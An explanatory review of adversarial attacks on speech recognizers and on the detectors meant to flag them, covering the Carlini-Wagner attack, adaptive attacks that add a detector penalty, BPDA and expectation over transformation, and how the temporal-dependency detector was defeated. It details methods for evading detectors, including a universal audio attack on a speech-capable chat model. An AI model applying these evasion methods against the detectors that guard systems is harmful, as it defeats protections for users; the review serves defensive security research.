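# Attacks on the detectors that protect speech recognizers

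## What does a detector beside a speech recognizer do?

Speech recognizers turn recorded speech into text. They caption videos, take dictation and pass spoken commands to phones, cars and household devices. Since 2018 researchers have known how to alter a recording so slightly that a listener barely notices, but the recognizer outputs a sentence nobody spoke. The altered recording is an *adversarial example*, and the sentence the attacker wants is the *target phrase*. One kind of defence leaves the recognizer unchanged and adds a second component, a *detector*, beside it. The detector lets a recording pass or flags it as adversarial, but does not repair the transcript.

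### From waveform to text

A computer stores a recording as a long list of numbers called samples. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, an open-source recognizer that takes in 16,000 samples per second of audio. Its first stage divides the samples into 50 frames per second and measures the strength of each frequency band in each frame. A neural network then outputs, for every frame, a probability for each letter, for the space and for a blank symbol. The last stage, the decoder, turns these probabilities into text by merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks, so "a a b _ _ b", where "_" is the blank, becomes "abb".

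Many frame sequences collapse into the same text, so the probability of a phrase is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that collapse into it. The CTC (connectionist temporal classification) loss is the negative logarithm of that sum, so a more likely phrase has a lower loss. Engineers train such a recognizer by adjusting the network's weights until the correct transcripts of a large collection of recordings have a low loss.

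The scheme is still in use. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (Kingsbury, Saon and colleagues, 2026) describes a recognizer, trained with the CTC loss, that condenses the audio to 12.5 steps a second and outputs a probability for each of 16,384 word fragments at every step. Other recognizers, such as OpenAI's Whisper, produce the transcript one fragment at a time, each conditioned on the audio and the text so far. In the public comparison *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025), models with this second kind of decoder had the lowest average word error rate (the number of word edits needed to turn the output into the correct transcript, divided by the correct transcript's length in words), while CTC models were much faster. This difference matters less to an attacker than the fact that, in all these designs, a computer can calculate how a small change to one sample of the recording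 would change the probability of any given phrase.

### How an attacker finds the change

Training holds the recordings fixed and adjusts the weights. The attack reverses this: the weights stay fixed and the attacker adjusts the recording. Write x for the original recording, δ for the change and t for the target phrase. Carlini and Wagner searched for the δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

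‖δ‖² + c · L(x + δ, t), with the peak of δ no higher than a cap τ

The first term measures the size of the change as the sum of its squared samples. The second is the CTC loss for the target phrase, and the constant c sets how much extra noise the attacker will accept to make that phrase more likely. A program runs x + δ through the recognizer, calculates which direction to move each sample to lower the sum of the two terms, takes a small step in that direction and repeats, up to 5,000 times. Once the recognizer outputs the target phrase, the program lowers the cap τ and continues until it can't find a quieter solution.

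Carlini and Wagner tried this on 100 clips with ten wrong target phrases each and succeeded every time. They measured *distortion* as the peak of the change relative to the peak of the speech. The mean was −31 decibels, which puts the largest change at about one thirty-fifth of the loudest speech sample, but 95% of the results lay between −45 and −15 decibels. At −15 decibels, the peak of the change is more than a sixth of the peak of the speech, which is hard to call hidden. Each example took about an hour to make on one graphics card, and none still worked after being played through a loudspeaker and recorded again.

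This was a *targeted* attack, and Carlini and Wagner counted it a success only if the output matched the phrase exactly. An *untargeted* attack aims only for a wrong transcript. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) point out that someone who wants to get hateful speech past an automatic filter needs only a transcript bad enough for the filter to miss it. Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks on speech were mostly uninteresting because a misspelt word does little for an attacker, but that judgement now looks too hasty.

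They also showed that the untargeted attack is much easier. Against the largest Whisper model, noise 40 decibels below the speech (a ten-thousandth of its energy) raised the word error rate from 1.6% to 34.1%. White noise had to be as loud as the speech to do the same damage. The targeted attack, with the target sentence "OK Google, browse to evil.com", succeeded on between 53% and 100% of recordings depending on the model, in a small sample of 17. It also needed more noise on the bigger multilingual models.

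Newer attacks have loosened the constraint that the attacker must have the whole recording first. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, used a language model to guess the speaker's next words and computed the noise for them in advance. They raised the error rate of the recognizer wav2vec 2.0 from about 2% to 35.6%, fast enough for live speech, but with noise only 20 decibels below it. Nor are speech-capable chat models exempt: *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (2025) describes a short audio segment that, placed before a user's speech, can make the model Qwen2-Audio output nothing. (Decibel figures from different papers are not directly comparable. Carlini and Wagner compared peaks, while the Whisper and wav2vec studies compared total energy, as a signal-to-noise ratio.)

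### Why add a detector instead of fixing the recognizer?

The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which means computing attacks during training and teaching the recognizer their correct transcripts. It works up to a point, but it makes the recognizer less accurate on ordinary speech. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021), adversarial training of a model built with Kaldi, a widely used toolkit, cut the success rate of one targeted attack to 30% but raised the word error rate on ordinary speech from 10.69% to 19.82%. Training against louder noise did not converge.

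Defences that need less computation also make recognition of clean speech worse. Olivier and Raj added random noise to every recording before a small Whisper model transcribed it, hoping to mask the attacker's noise. Under an untargeted attack the error rate fell from 90.3% to 35.6%, but on clean speech it rose from 3.4% to 9.6%. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)*, look for a different approach because these defences often make recognition of clean speech worse and because generating adversarial examples for a large training set takes a lot of computation.

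Adding a detector doesn't require retraining the recognizer, and a benign recording that passes gets the same transcript as it would without the detector. However, the defender loses the transcript of every recording the detector flags. That loss is acceptable in a targeted attack on a voice-controlled lock, because refusing the command is the safe outcome. It is a bigger problem when the attacker only wants to stop the transcription, since a flagged recording isn't transcribed either.

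Published detectors fall into three main families:

- *Trained classifiers.* The defender collects honest and adversarial recordings and trains a second model to tell them apart, as Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018), in *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, did with decision trees.
- *Comparison of transcripts.* The detector transcribes the recording twice, for instance before and after compression, and flags it if the two texts differ too much; Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, measure the difference as a character error rate, which counts edits by letter instead of by word.
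- *Signals from inside the model.* The detector looks at the recognizer's own probabilities, for example at how evenly they spread over the possible outputs at each step, on the assumption that an attack leaves the recognizer unusually uncertain.

The second family relies on an observation that Carlini and Wagner had already made about their own attack. Random noise too weak to change the transcript of normal speech was enough to stop an adversarial example from being transcribed as its target phrase. Much of the later research disputes whether adversarial examples are inherently this fragile, or only when their makers had no reason to make them robust.

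### Thresholds, false alarms and rare attacks

Most detectors score how suspicious a recording is and flag it if the score exceeds a *threshold*. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more benign recordings. A detector's *false positive rate* is the share of benign recordings it flags. Rajaratnam and colleagues had six checks vote on each recording. Lowering the number of votes needed for an alarm from three to two raised the share of attacks caught from 88.1% to 91.2%, but it also raised the share of alarms that were false.

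Each threshold gives a different pair of rates, so papers often summarize a detector by its *AUC*, the area under the curve that plots attacks caught against false positives over all thresholds. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial recording scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It is convenient for comparing detectors but can be very misleading about any one of them. If 2% of honest recordings score higher than every attack and the other 98% score lower than every attack, the AUC is 0.98. But an operator who can tolerate only a 1% false positive rate must set the threshold above every attack's score, so the detector catches no attacks.

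For this reason, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in their study of image detectors, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, asked researchers to report, at a minimum, the share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) likewise recommends computing the AUC only over false positive rates an operator could accept.

Even 1% may be far too many. Suppose a voice service receives 1,000,000 commands a day, of which 10 are attacks, and its detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of honest commands:

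| | Commands a day | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 10 | 9 or 10 |
| Honest | 999,990 | about 10,000 |

Roughly one alarm in a thousand is real, because honest commands outnumber attacks by 100,000 to 1. The detector flags only a small share of honest commands, but these false alarms still far outnumber the attacks it catches. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. The figure of 10 attacks is invented, but the conclusion holds even with 100 attacks a day, when about 99 alarms in 100 would still be false.

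Security researchers call this the base-rate fallacy. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces the warning to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on detecting intruders on computer networks. It finds that most newer learned detectors in that field still have false-alarm rates of around one in a hundred.

Speech detectors have the same difficulty, but the usual test sets don't show it. Rajaratnam and colleagues tested their voting detector on equal numbers of attacks and benign clips, and 93.5% of its alarms were correct. Their figures imply a false positive rate of about 6%. On the hypothetical service above, the same detector would catch nine attacks a day and raise about 63,000 false alarms.

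The harm from false positives depends on what happens after an alarm. If the device only asks the speaker to repeat the command, a 1% false positive rate means one needless request in every hundred commands, which many users would put up with. If a person has to listen to each flagged clip, reviewing 10,000 clips a day would take a whole department.

### Three attackers

All these rates depend on the attacks in the test set, and therefore on what the attacker knew. Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study described three types of attacker, and later reviews such as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) adopted them.

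The *zero-knowledge* attacker does not know that a detector exists and computes the attack against the recognizer alone. Such an attack is called *oblivious*. A detector that misses it is useless, but catching it shows only that the detector works against attacks that nobody designed to avoid it. Hussain and colleagues call this bare-minimum security.

The *perfect-knowledge* attacker knows the recognizer, the detector and every parameter of both, so the attack is *white-box*. It is also *adaptive*, because it is designed to defeat the two together. Only a test against this attacker gives evidence of whether the detector will still work once its design is public. A detector can do well against oblivious attacks and fail completely against adaptive ones. One of the image detectors in the 2017 study, a second neural network trained to separate ordinary images from adversarial ones, caught 98%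 of oblivious attacks on handwritten digits. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the classifier and that detector together, they evaded both every time, with changes only about a tenth larger. Even a detector that passes this test may fail against a better attack than the one its testers tried.

The *limited-knowledge* attacker falls between these two, knowing that a detector is there and what kind it is, but unable to see the trained detector itself. Definitions vary. In the 2017 study, this attacker also knows how the defender trained the detector and can build a substitute from similar data; *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) assumes the attacker knows the detector's type and the features it uses. An attacker may also have full access to the recognizer, which is often free to download, while the detector remains a *black box* that only takes in recordings and returns verdicts.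 Limited-knowledge attacks test whether secrecy protects the system. Carlini and Wagner considered this test worth running only for a detector that catches the oblivious attack but fails against the fully informed one. If the oblivious attack already succeeds, the attacker needs no knowledge of the detector, and if the fully informed attack fails, a less informed one should fail too.

An attack on a recognizer without a detector succeeds if adding a small change δ to a recording x makes the recognizer output the target phrase. The two attackers who know of the detector must also keep its score for x + δ below the threshold that sets off the alarm.

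## How does the attack change when the attacker knows about the detector?

An attacker who knows about the detector has to satisfy it as well as the recognizer, and usually does so by adding a third term to the sum that the attack program minimizes. If s(x + δ) is the detector's score for the altered recording and θ is the threshold, the new sum is

‖δ‖² + c · L(x + δ, t) + λ · max(0, s(x + δ) − θ), with the peak of δ no higher than τ

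The first two terms and the cap τ come unchanged from Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech. The third term is zero when the detector accepts the recording, and it grows as the score rises above the threshold. The constant λ sets how heavily an alarm is penalized, just as c does for a wrong transcript.

The search works as before, except that the program runs each altered recording through both the recognizer and the detector, and lowers the cap only once a recording that produces the target phrase gets past the detector. The slopes that guide each step, one for every sample, make up the *gradient*.

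### A worked example with two numbers

Suppose a recording consisted of two numbers, x1 and x2. The recognizer outputs the target phrase whenever x1 + x2 is at least 2, and the detector flags any recording with x2 above 0.5. The original recording is (0, 0), and the size of a change is the straight-line distance from (0, 0) to the changed recording.

An oblivious attacker moves to the nearest point on the line x1 + x2 = 2, which is (1, 1), a change of size √2, or 1.41. The detector flags this every time because x2 is above 0.5. An adaptive attacker looks for the nearest point on or beyond the line where x2 is no higher than 0.5. That point is (1.5, 0.5), at a distance of √2.5, or 1.58, so evading the detector takes only 12% more distortion.

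The example also explains the "max(0, …)" in the third term. Suppose the attacker leaves it out and simply adds λ · x2 to the squared size of the change. Among the points that produce the target phrase, the program then settles on these:

| λ | Result | Size of change | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 1.41 | flags it |
| 1 | (1.25, 0.75) | 1.46 | flags it |
| 2 | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.58 | lets it pass |
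| 4 | (2, 0) | 2.00 | lets it pass |

If λ is too low, the detector catches the attack. If it is too high, the program lowers the score more than necessary, which adds distortion. Only λ = 2 gives the smallest undetected change, and an attacker can't know that value beforehand. With the "max" restored, any λ of 2 or more leads to (1.5, 0.5), because the term has no further effect once the score reaches the threshold.

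Carlini and Wagner had already used this idea against the recognizer. The CTC loss keeps pushing for more certainty about letters that the recognizer already outputs correctly. They replaced it with a loss that leaves those letters alone, and the mean distortion fell from −31 to −38 decibels. However, the resulting audio was only guaranteed to work against a simple decoder that picks the most likely symbol in each frame.

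One option for the defender in the two-number world is a stricter threshold. If the detector flags every x2 above 0, the attacker has to move the input to (2, 0), which is 41% further than in the oblivious attack. But the detector also flags every unaltered recording with a positive x2.

The other option is to measure x1 + x2 itself and flag anything that reaches 2. No recording can then produce the target phrase and pass. But the detector also flags every honest speaker who says the phrase, because this recognizer decides using only x1 + x2. This effectively bans the phrase, which might be fine for a command that nobody has reason to speak aloud, but not for "open the door".

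A useful detector therefore has to measure something that differs between an adversarial recording and an ordinary one with the same transcript, and that the attacker can't easily change. In the example, x2 may meet the first requirement but it fails the second. Real attackers also have far more freedom, because they can adjust 16,000 numbers in each second of audio. This is why a high detection rate against oblivious attacks is such weak evidence, although it doesn't prove that evasion is always easy.

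### Setting the weight on real networks

The boundaries of real networks are not straight lines, and a λ that works at the end of the search can be wrong at the start. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) point out that in the worst case no single value works throughout. They studied detectors that protect image classifiers, where the attacker wants a wrong label rather than a wrong transcript. Attacks with a badly chosen λ often produced an image that was far below the detector's threshold but that the classifier still labelled correctly. They call this *perturbation waste*, because the attack has used its allowed distortion on the wrong condition.

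Their simplest remedy drops λ. At each step, the program checks whether the classifier outputs the target label. If it doesn't, the program takes a step only to fool the classifier. If it does, the program takes a step only to lower the detector's score. When the two gradients point in opposite directions, each step undoes the one before, and the program can alternate between them forever. So a second version removes from each step the part that would, to a first approximation, change the other score.

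Researchers tested these attacks on four published detectors, with white-box access and the threshold set so that each detector flagged 5% of unmodified images. The original papers had reported attack success rates between 2% and 13%. The better of the two new attacks succeeded 83% to 100% of the time when no pixel could change by more than 1% of its range, and every time when the limit was about 3%. For one detector, the researchers replaced the original classifier with a small neural network, so that result is stronger evidence against the features the detector used than against the published system.

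Neither version of the attack was better in every case. Against a detector that uses the classifier's inner layers, the simple version succeeded 83% of the time and the refined one only 37%. Bryniarski and colleagues discourage researchers from applying their method blindly.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own loss function. They advise against adding extra terms to that function when the attacker can do without them. For example, the attacker can pick an unaltered image with a different label and change the original image until an inner layer of the classifier responds to both in the same way. A detector that relies on that layer then has little information for telling the two images apart. Against a speech recognizer, the attacker would alter the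 audio until the recognizer's internal response matched its response to an unaltered recording of the target phrase.

They also warn about losses that are such a poor proxy for success that even a perfect search would produce a recording that fails. Evaluating a weak defence with such a loss makes it look strong.

### When the detector has no usable gradient

Everything so far assumes that the attacker can calculate how the detector's score changes with each sample. Many detectors contain a step that prevents this. For example, a detector might round every sample to the nearest tenth before scoring. The values 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33 all become 0.3, so a tiny change to a sample usually makes no difference to the score. The calculated slope is zero almost everywhere, and the attacker's program can't use it to choose how to change the audio.

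Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that many defences seemed strong because the usual search could no longer find the adversarial examples, even though they still existed. They traced the search's failure to operations like rounding, to randomness, and to very long computations in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes.

Attackers can get around rounding with *backward pass differentiable approximation*, or BPDA. A program calculates a gradient in two passes. The forward pass computes the output from the input, and the backward pass works from the output back to the input, multiplying the slopes of all the steps. With BPDA, the attacker keeps the forward pass unchanged but, in the backward pass, replaces rounding with a smooth function that approximates it.

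For rounding or compression the stand-in can be very crude. Both return something close to what went in, so the attacker pretends that they change nothing and have a slope of 1. If g is the compression and f is the rest of the system, then

gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at g(x)

The attacker compresses the recording, calculates the gradient for the compressed version and applies it to the uncompressed one. Each step is slightly off, so the search takes more steps, but the errors matter little over many steps. The forward pass still has to use the real compression. When Athalye and colleagues replaced a defence's real operation with an approximation in both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

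If the detector compares the transcripts before and after such a transformation, the third term of the sum can be a second CTC loss, computed on the transformed recording with the same target phrase.

Randomness needs a different treatment. Suppose the detector adds fresh noise to the recording each time before scoring it. A gradient calculated with one draw of the noise is correct for that draw only, and the attacker doesn't know which draw will come next. The attacker therefore calculates the gradient for n different draws r₁ to rₙ and follows the average:

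(1/n) · [gradient with r₁ + gradient with r₂ + … + gradient with rₙ]

*Expectation over transformation* (EOT) finds a change that works for most random draws instead of just one, so randomness protects the system only to the extent that no such change exists. Athalye and colleagues needed only ten draws per step to defeat a classifier that randomly switched off some of its neurons.

They also attacked a defence that randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers had considered an attack that accounted for many random patterns computationally impossible, and their own strongest attack left the classifier 32.8% accurate. EOT reduced that accuracy to zero, even though an attack counted as a success only if it fooled the classifier in all ten trials.

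Speech attackers face a similar problem even without a detector, because a room distorts a recording in ways they can't predict. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) computed changes to audio that still worked after realistic simulated room distortions.

Athalye and colleagues applied their methods to nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018, all of which were designed to withstand white-box attacks according to their designers. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the methods defeated six of those completely and one partially. One of the six encoded each pixel as a row of on-off values. Its accuracy was 50% under its designers' own attack and 0% under BPDA. The other two defences used adversarial training and did not hide their gradients. The claims made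 for them held up but were modest, since one classifier was right 47% of the time under attack and the other 15%.

Most of the nine defenses were meant to classify altered images correctly. Only one was a detector, based on the distances between an input and its neighbours. Even an attacker who knew nothing about it could evade it by making the classifier very confident of the wrong label.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that a defence is hiding gradients rather than being robust. One is a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack, and another is a single large step that beats a search using many small steps. An attacker who may change the input without limit should succeed every time. If not, the attack is broken, and its failure is not evidence that the defence works.

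### The ten image detectors of 2017

A year earlier, in 2017, Carlini and Wagner had examined ten detectors in a similar way, distinguishing attackers by what they knew. All ten detectors failed. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. The table shows how much more distortion the fully informed attacker needed, measured as straight-line distance. The digits are small greyscale scans of handwriting, and the photos are small colour pictures.

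| Detector | Images | Without detector | With detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an extra "adversarial" label | digits | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Separate network that examines the image | digits | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Network attached to the classifier's inner layers | photos | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Blurring before classification | digits | 2.05 | 2.05 | none |
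| Density of similar training images | digits | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |
| Disagreement under random dropout | digits | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |

Blurring is the clearest case of a defence that works only against attackers who don't account for it. It undid 80% of such attacks when they had only just fooled the classifier. But a blur acts as one more layer at the front of the network, so an attacker can compute the attack through it. When Carlini and Wagner did this, the blur made the attack no harder.

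The density detector compares the classifier's internal response to an image with its responses to training images with the same label, and flags the image if few are similar. Evading it on digits required the largest changes, which were big enough for people to begin to notice. On photos the detector was useless, because it scored the adversarial image as more typical than the original four times out of five.

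Another detector worked because the border pixels of the digit images are almost always black, and ordinary attacks make some of them slightly grey. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged.

The detector that resisted attack best used *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network. It ran the classifier 30 times on each image and flagged the image if the answers disagreed. The first adaptive attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to their loss function, in which the disagreement score varied so widely that no single weight could balance it against the other terms.

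They then dropped the score and looked for inputs that a whole set of randomly thinned networks would all give the target label, which is essentially EOT. This succeeded 98% of the time. The distortion on photos rose about fivefold but remained invisible, and this detector was the only one of the ten that they did not consider completely broken.

The method also applies to speech, since it only needs a recognizer and a detector whose gradients the attacker can calculate or approximate. The percentages above don't carry over to speech, because the attacker has to produce a whole phrase and listeners judge noise differently from how viewers judge pixels.

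### Detectors that are themselves trained networks

The least effective detectors in the 2017 study were those that used a second neural network to recognize adversarial examples. If small computed changes can fool the first network, there is little reason to expect that they can't fool the second. A trained network also gives the attacker a smooth gradient, so the attack doesn't need BPDA.

Keeping the trained detector secret didn't help much. Carlini and Wagner gave half of the training images to the attacker and the other half to the defender. Attacks computed on the attacker's version of the retrained classifier also fooled the defender's version 98% of the time, with only 4% more distortion than the same kind of attack needed without a defence.

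*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017), which proposed the detector attached to the inner layers, already describes a *dynamic adversary* who fools the classifier and the detector together. The paper proposes hardening the detector by training it against this adversary, computing new attacks at every step because the detector keeps changing. Carlini and Wagner trained their copy of the detector without this hardening, so their result doesn't settle how well the hardened version would do.

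*Adversarial Example Detection by Classification for Deep Speech Recognition* (Samizade, Tan and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the first trained detectors for speech, a small convolutional network trained on the frequency features of each recording. The study used two sets of attacks. One contained 900 recordings made with Carlini and Wagner's white-box method against DeepSpeech. The other contained 1,800 one-word commands made against a single-word recognizer with a black-box method, which tries changes and keeps the most effective ones. Each set also included an equal number of unaltered recordings.

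| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| White-box attacks | White-box attacks | 99.3% |
| White-box attacks | Black-box attacks | 82.1% |
| Black-box attacks | White-box attacks | 48.8% |
| Black-box attacks | Black-box attacks | 98.4% |
| Both | White-box attacks | 95.5% |
| Both | Black-box attacks | 96.4% |

Half the recordings were unaltered, so an accuracy of 48.8% is no better than chance. Part of the drop may come from other differences between the two sets. Their source recordings differ, and the detector was trained only on single words but tested on sentences of up to seven seconds. Even so, the detector seems to have learned the traces of particular attack programs more than anything common to adversarial speech.

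An adaptive attacker would also remove the traces that the detector looks for. Samizade and colleagues did not test such an attacker, so their 99.3% applies only to attacks made without regard to the detector and of a kind it had seen in training. The detector computes its score from frequency features much like DeepSpeech's, and Carlini and Wagner had already calculated gradients through those, so an attacker could add the score directly to the loss that the attack minimizes. How much more noise this would take is an open question, but the detector is probably not much harder to fool than the recognizer it protects.

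More recent evidence comes from detectors with a different job. Audio deepfake detectors decide whether a voice is real or synthetic, and they too are trained networks that score a recording. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, attacked three of them with white-box access. They started from 600 synthetic recordings that the detectors had identified correctly and tried to make them pass as real:

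| Deepfake detector | Peak of the change limited | Total energy of the change limited | Smallest change sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 94.0% | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| RawGAT-ST | 73.2% | 91.2% | 97.9% |
| Res-TSSDNet | 82.5% | 97.8% | 100.0% |

For the first column, the attacker could change each sample by at most 0.5% of the maximum amplitude. The differences between the detectors mean little, because Kayhan and Yan adjusted the number of search steps for each one to reach similar success rates. The attacker also had an easier task than against a protected recognizer, since it only had to fool one network and didn't have to produce a phrase. But a trained network that fails this often when attacked alone seems unlikely to protect a recognizer.

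Kayhan and Yan's own defence adds a gate that detects adversarial changes, as the detectors for speech recognizers do. The gate lightly cleans the recording with a diffusion model, a network that adds noise to its input and then removes it, and checks how much the deepfake detector's score changes. The score barely changes for honest recordings, while a large drop suggests that the cleaning has damaged a carefully computed adversarial change. Against oblivious attacks, the gate flagged at least 90% of the adversarial recordings.

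They then attacked the complete system, using BPDA to treat the cleaning as if it changed nothing and EOT to average over eight random draws per step. The gate caught only about a third of the adversarial recordings, while flagging 4% to 6% of benign ones. The adversarial scores clustered just below the gate's threshold, much as the point (1.5, 0.5) lies exactly at the edge in the two-number example.

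The attack did less damage when it also had to evade the defence. Kayhan and Yan measure the damage with the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a detector accepts fakes as often as it rejects real voices. Under attack, the rate was 64% for AASIST alone and 25% with the defence, and 23% for RawGAT-ST alone and 13% with the defence. These figures come from 120 synthetic and 120 real recordings and a search of only 20 steps, whereas the attack on DeepSpeech used up to 5,000. Kayhan and Yan acknowledge that a longer search, or one with more random draws, might do more damage.

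## Why did the temporal-dependency detector fail after passing its own tests?

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), unlike Samizade and colleagues, tested their own detector against attackers who knew how it worked. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, they reported that it resisted the three adaptive attacks they designed. A leading machine-learning conference accepted the paper for 2019. A year later, another group repeated one of the three attacks with small changes and evaded the detector every time.

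### A test on half a recording

A recognizer's output for the first half of a sentence usually matches the beginning of its output for the whole sentence. Yang and colleagues attribute this to *temporal dependency*, the way each moment of speech relates to the moments around it. They expected adversarial examples to lack this consistency. An oblivious attack searches for noise that makes the recognizer output the target phrase for the complete recording, and no term in the attack's sum depends on the output for only part of the recording.

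The detector transcribes the first part of the recording, usually half, on its own. It also transcribes the whole recording and keeps the beginning of that transcript, up to the length of the first. The score is the word error rate between the two texts, and a high score flags the recording as a suspected attack. The method needs no training or access to the recognizer's workings, and it adds one shorter transcription.

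These are the examples that Yang and colleagues give, all made from the same recording:

| Recording | Transcript of the whole | Transcript of the first half alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | then good bye said the rats and they went home | then good bye said the raps |
| Short target phrase | hey google | he is |
| Medium target phrase | this is an adversarial example | thes on adequate |
| Long target phrase | hey google please cancel my medical appointment | he goes cancer |

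The cut changed one word in six in the unaltered recording, so its score is about 17%. Every compared word differed in each adversarial recording, so those scores are 100%. Any threshold between 17% and 100% separates the unaltered recording from the adversarial ones.

The main tests used DeepSpeech and two public collections of English speech, Common Voice and LibriSpeech. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, run without trying to evade the detector, the detector's AUC was 0.936 on Common Voice and 0.930 on LibriSpeech. A small neural network trained to separate unaltered from adversarial recordings reached only 0.712 and 0.645. On LibriSpeech, the detector's AUC varied only from 0.930 to 0.955 across five cut points between one half and five sixths of the recording.

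These are good results for such a simple method, but they come from at most 100 recordings per collection, which is too few to measure a false positive rate of 1%. Yang and colleagues also left out a set of one-second recordings of single words, because these have little temporal structure to test.

### The designers' own attacks

Yang and colleagues then attacked the detector themselves. They expected this to be difficult because the score comes from counting the edits between two texts, and such a count has no usable gradient. So they tried three indirect attacks.

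The *segment attack* adds noise only to the first half of the recording, to try to make the transcripts agree. It succeeded on one of the 50 recordings (2%) from each collection. In one failure, the speaker said "and he leaned against the wall, lost in reverie", and the target phrase was "this is an adversarial example". The recognizer transcribed the whole recording as "this is an adversarial losin ver". The last two words are left over from "lost in reverie", which the attack had not altered.

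The *concatenation attack* alters the two halves of a recording separately and then joins them. In one trial, the recognizer transcribed the first half alone as "this is an" and the second half alone as "adversarial example", as intended. It transcribed the joined recording as "this is a quantity of people and set to work in a lift", most of which is the original sentence. A variant that put the entire phrase into the first half and made the second half transcribe as silence failed in the same way.

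*Adversarial Audio Attacks that Evade Temporal Dependency* (Liu and Ditzler, 2020) explains why cutting and joining recordings has such a large effect on DeepSpeech. Its network processes a recording in both directions, carrying one summary forward from the start and another backward from the end. Removing the second half changes the backward summary that reaches the first half, and noise computed for one summary may not work with another. Joining two halves causes the same problem.

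The two attacks' failures are little evidence of how hard the detector is to evade, though Yang and colleagues may be right that they are a sign of how much temporal dependency matters in audio. The detector accepts any recording whose transcript agrees with that of its first half, and neither attack searched directly for such a recording. The concatenation attack did not even run the joined audio through the recognizer while computing the noise.

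The third route, the *combination attack*, does search for it. It minimizes

‖δ‖² + c · [L(x + δ, t) + L((x + δ)ₖ, tₖ)]

where (x + δ)ₖ is the first part of the altered recording, up to the cut k, and tₖ is the corresponding part of the target phrase. A second CTC loss, which has a gradient, stands in for the edit count.

When attacker and defender both cut at one half, this attack reduced the AUC by word error rate to 0.607. By character error rate it was 0.518, close to guessing. But when the attacker prepared for a cut at one half and the defender cut at two thirds, the AUC was 0.957. That suggested a remedy, which was to pick a new cut at random for each recording, somewhere between 20% and 80% of its length. The attacker can respond by preparing for several cuts at once, with one extra loss for each. The AUCs by word error rate were:

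| Cuts the attacker prepared for | Defender cuts at 1/2 | Defender cuts at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.607 | 0.889 |
| 1/2, 2/3 | 0.633 | 0.801 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 | 0.665 | 0.785 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 0.701 | 0.742 |
| 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6 | 0.736 | 0.734 |
| Random | 0.880 | 0.873 |

Yang and colleagues concluded that the version with random cuts appears robust in all cases. This was reasonable, since two attacks had failed outright and the third worked well only for an attacker who knew where the cut would fall. They had also shown in the same paper that they could break defences, with adaptive attacks that defeated three input transformations at least 90% of the time.

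The paper's own figures were already less reassuring than its conclusion. The main text gives 0.785 and 0.889 for the random defender against an attacker with fixed cuts, but the two lowest values in the right-hand column appear only in the appendix. The random defender got weaker with each cut the attacker added, through the fifth.

The AUCs in the left-hand column are higher than they should be. Here the attacker knows the defender's cut and has prepared for it, and nothing limits the noise. If the search had succeeded, the two transcripts of every adversarial recording would agree exactly and the score would be zero. No unaltered recording can score lower than that, and some score higher, as "raps" for "rats" did, so the AUC would be 0.5 or less. It was 0.607 at its lowest and rose to 0.736 as the attacker added cuts, so the search was failing to find recordings that met the conditions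 it had been given.

### The same attack, repeated with care

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen published defences, and this detector was the only one not designed for images. They considered the combination attack almost exactly right, which made its failure suspicious, because an attack with no limit on the noise should always succeed. In this case, with enough noise the attacker could turn the recording into an ordinary recording of someone saying the target phrase, which would pass the detector.

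Tramèr and colleagues could not establish why the attack by Yang and colleagues had failed. They suspected the constant c, which sets the weight of both losses together, where they expected a separate weight for each. They also suspected a bug, because the code for the original attack on DeepSpeech is hard to debug, since an extra condition can easily go wrong in the loop that keeps lowering the cap on the noise. Yang and colleagues had not released their attack code, so both suspicions remain guesses. The shared weight can't be the whole explanation, because the attack that Tramèr and colleagues then built also gave the two losses equal weight, and it worked.

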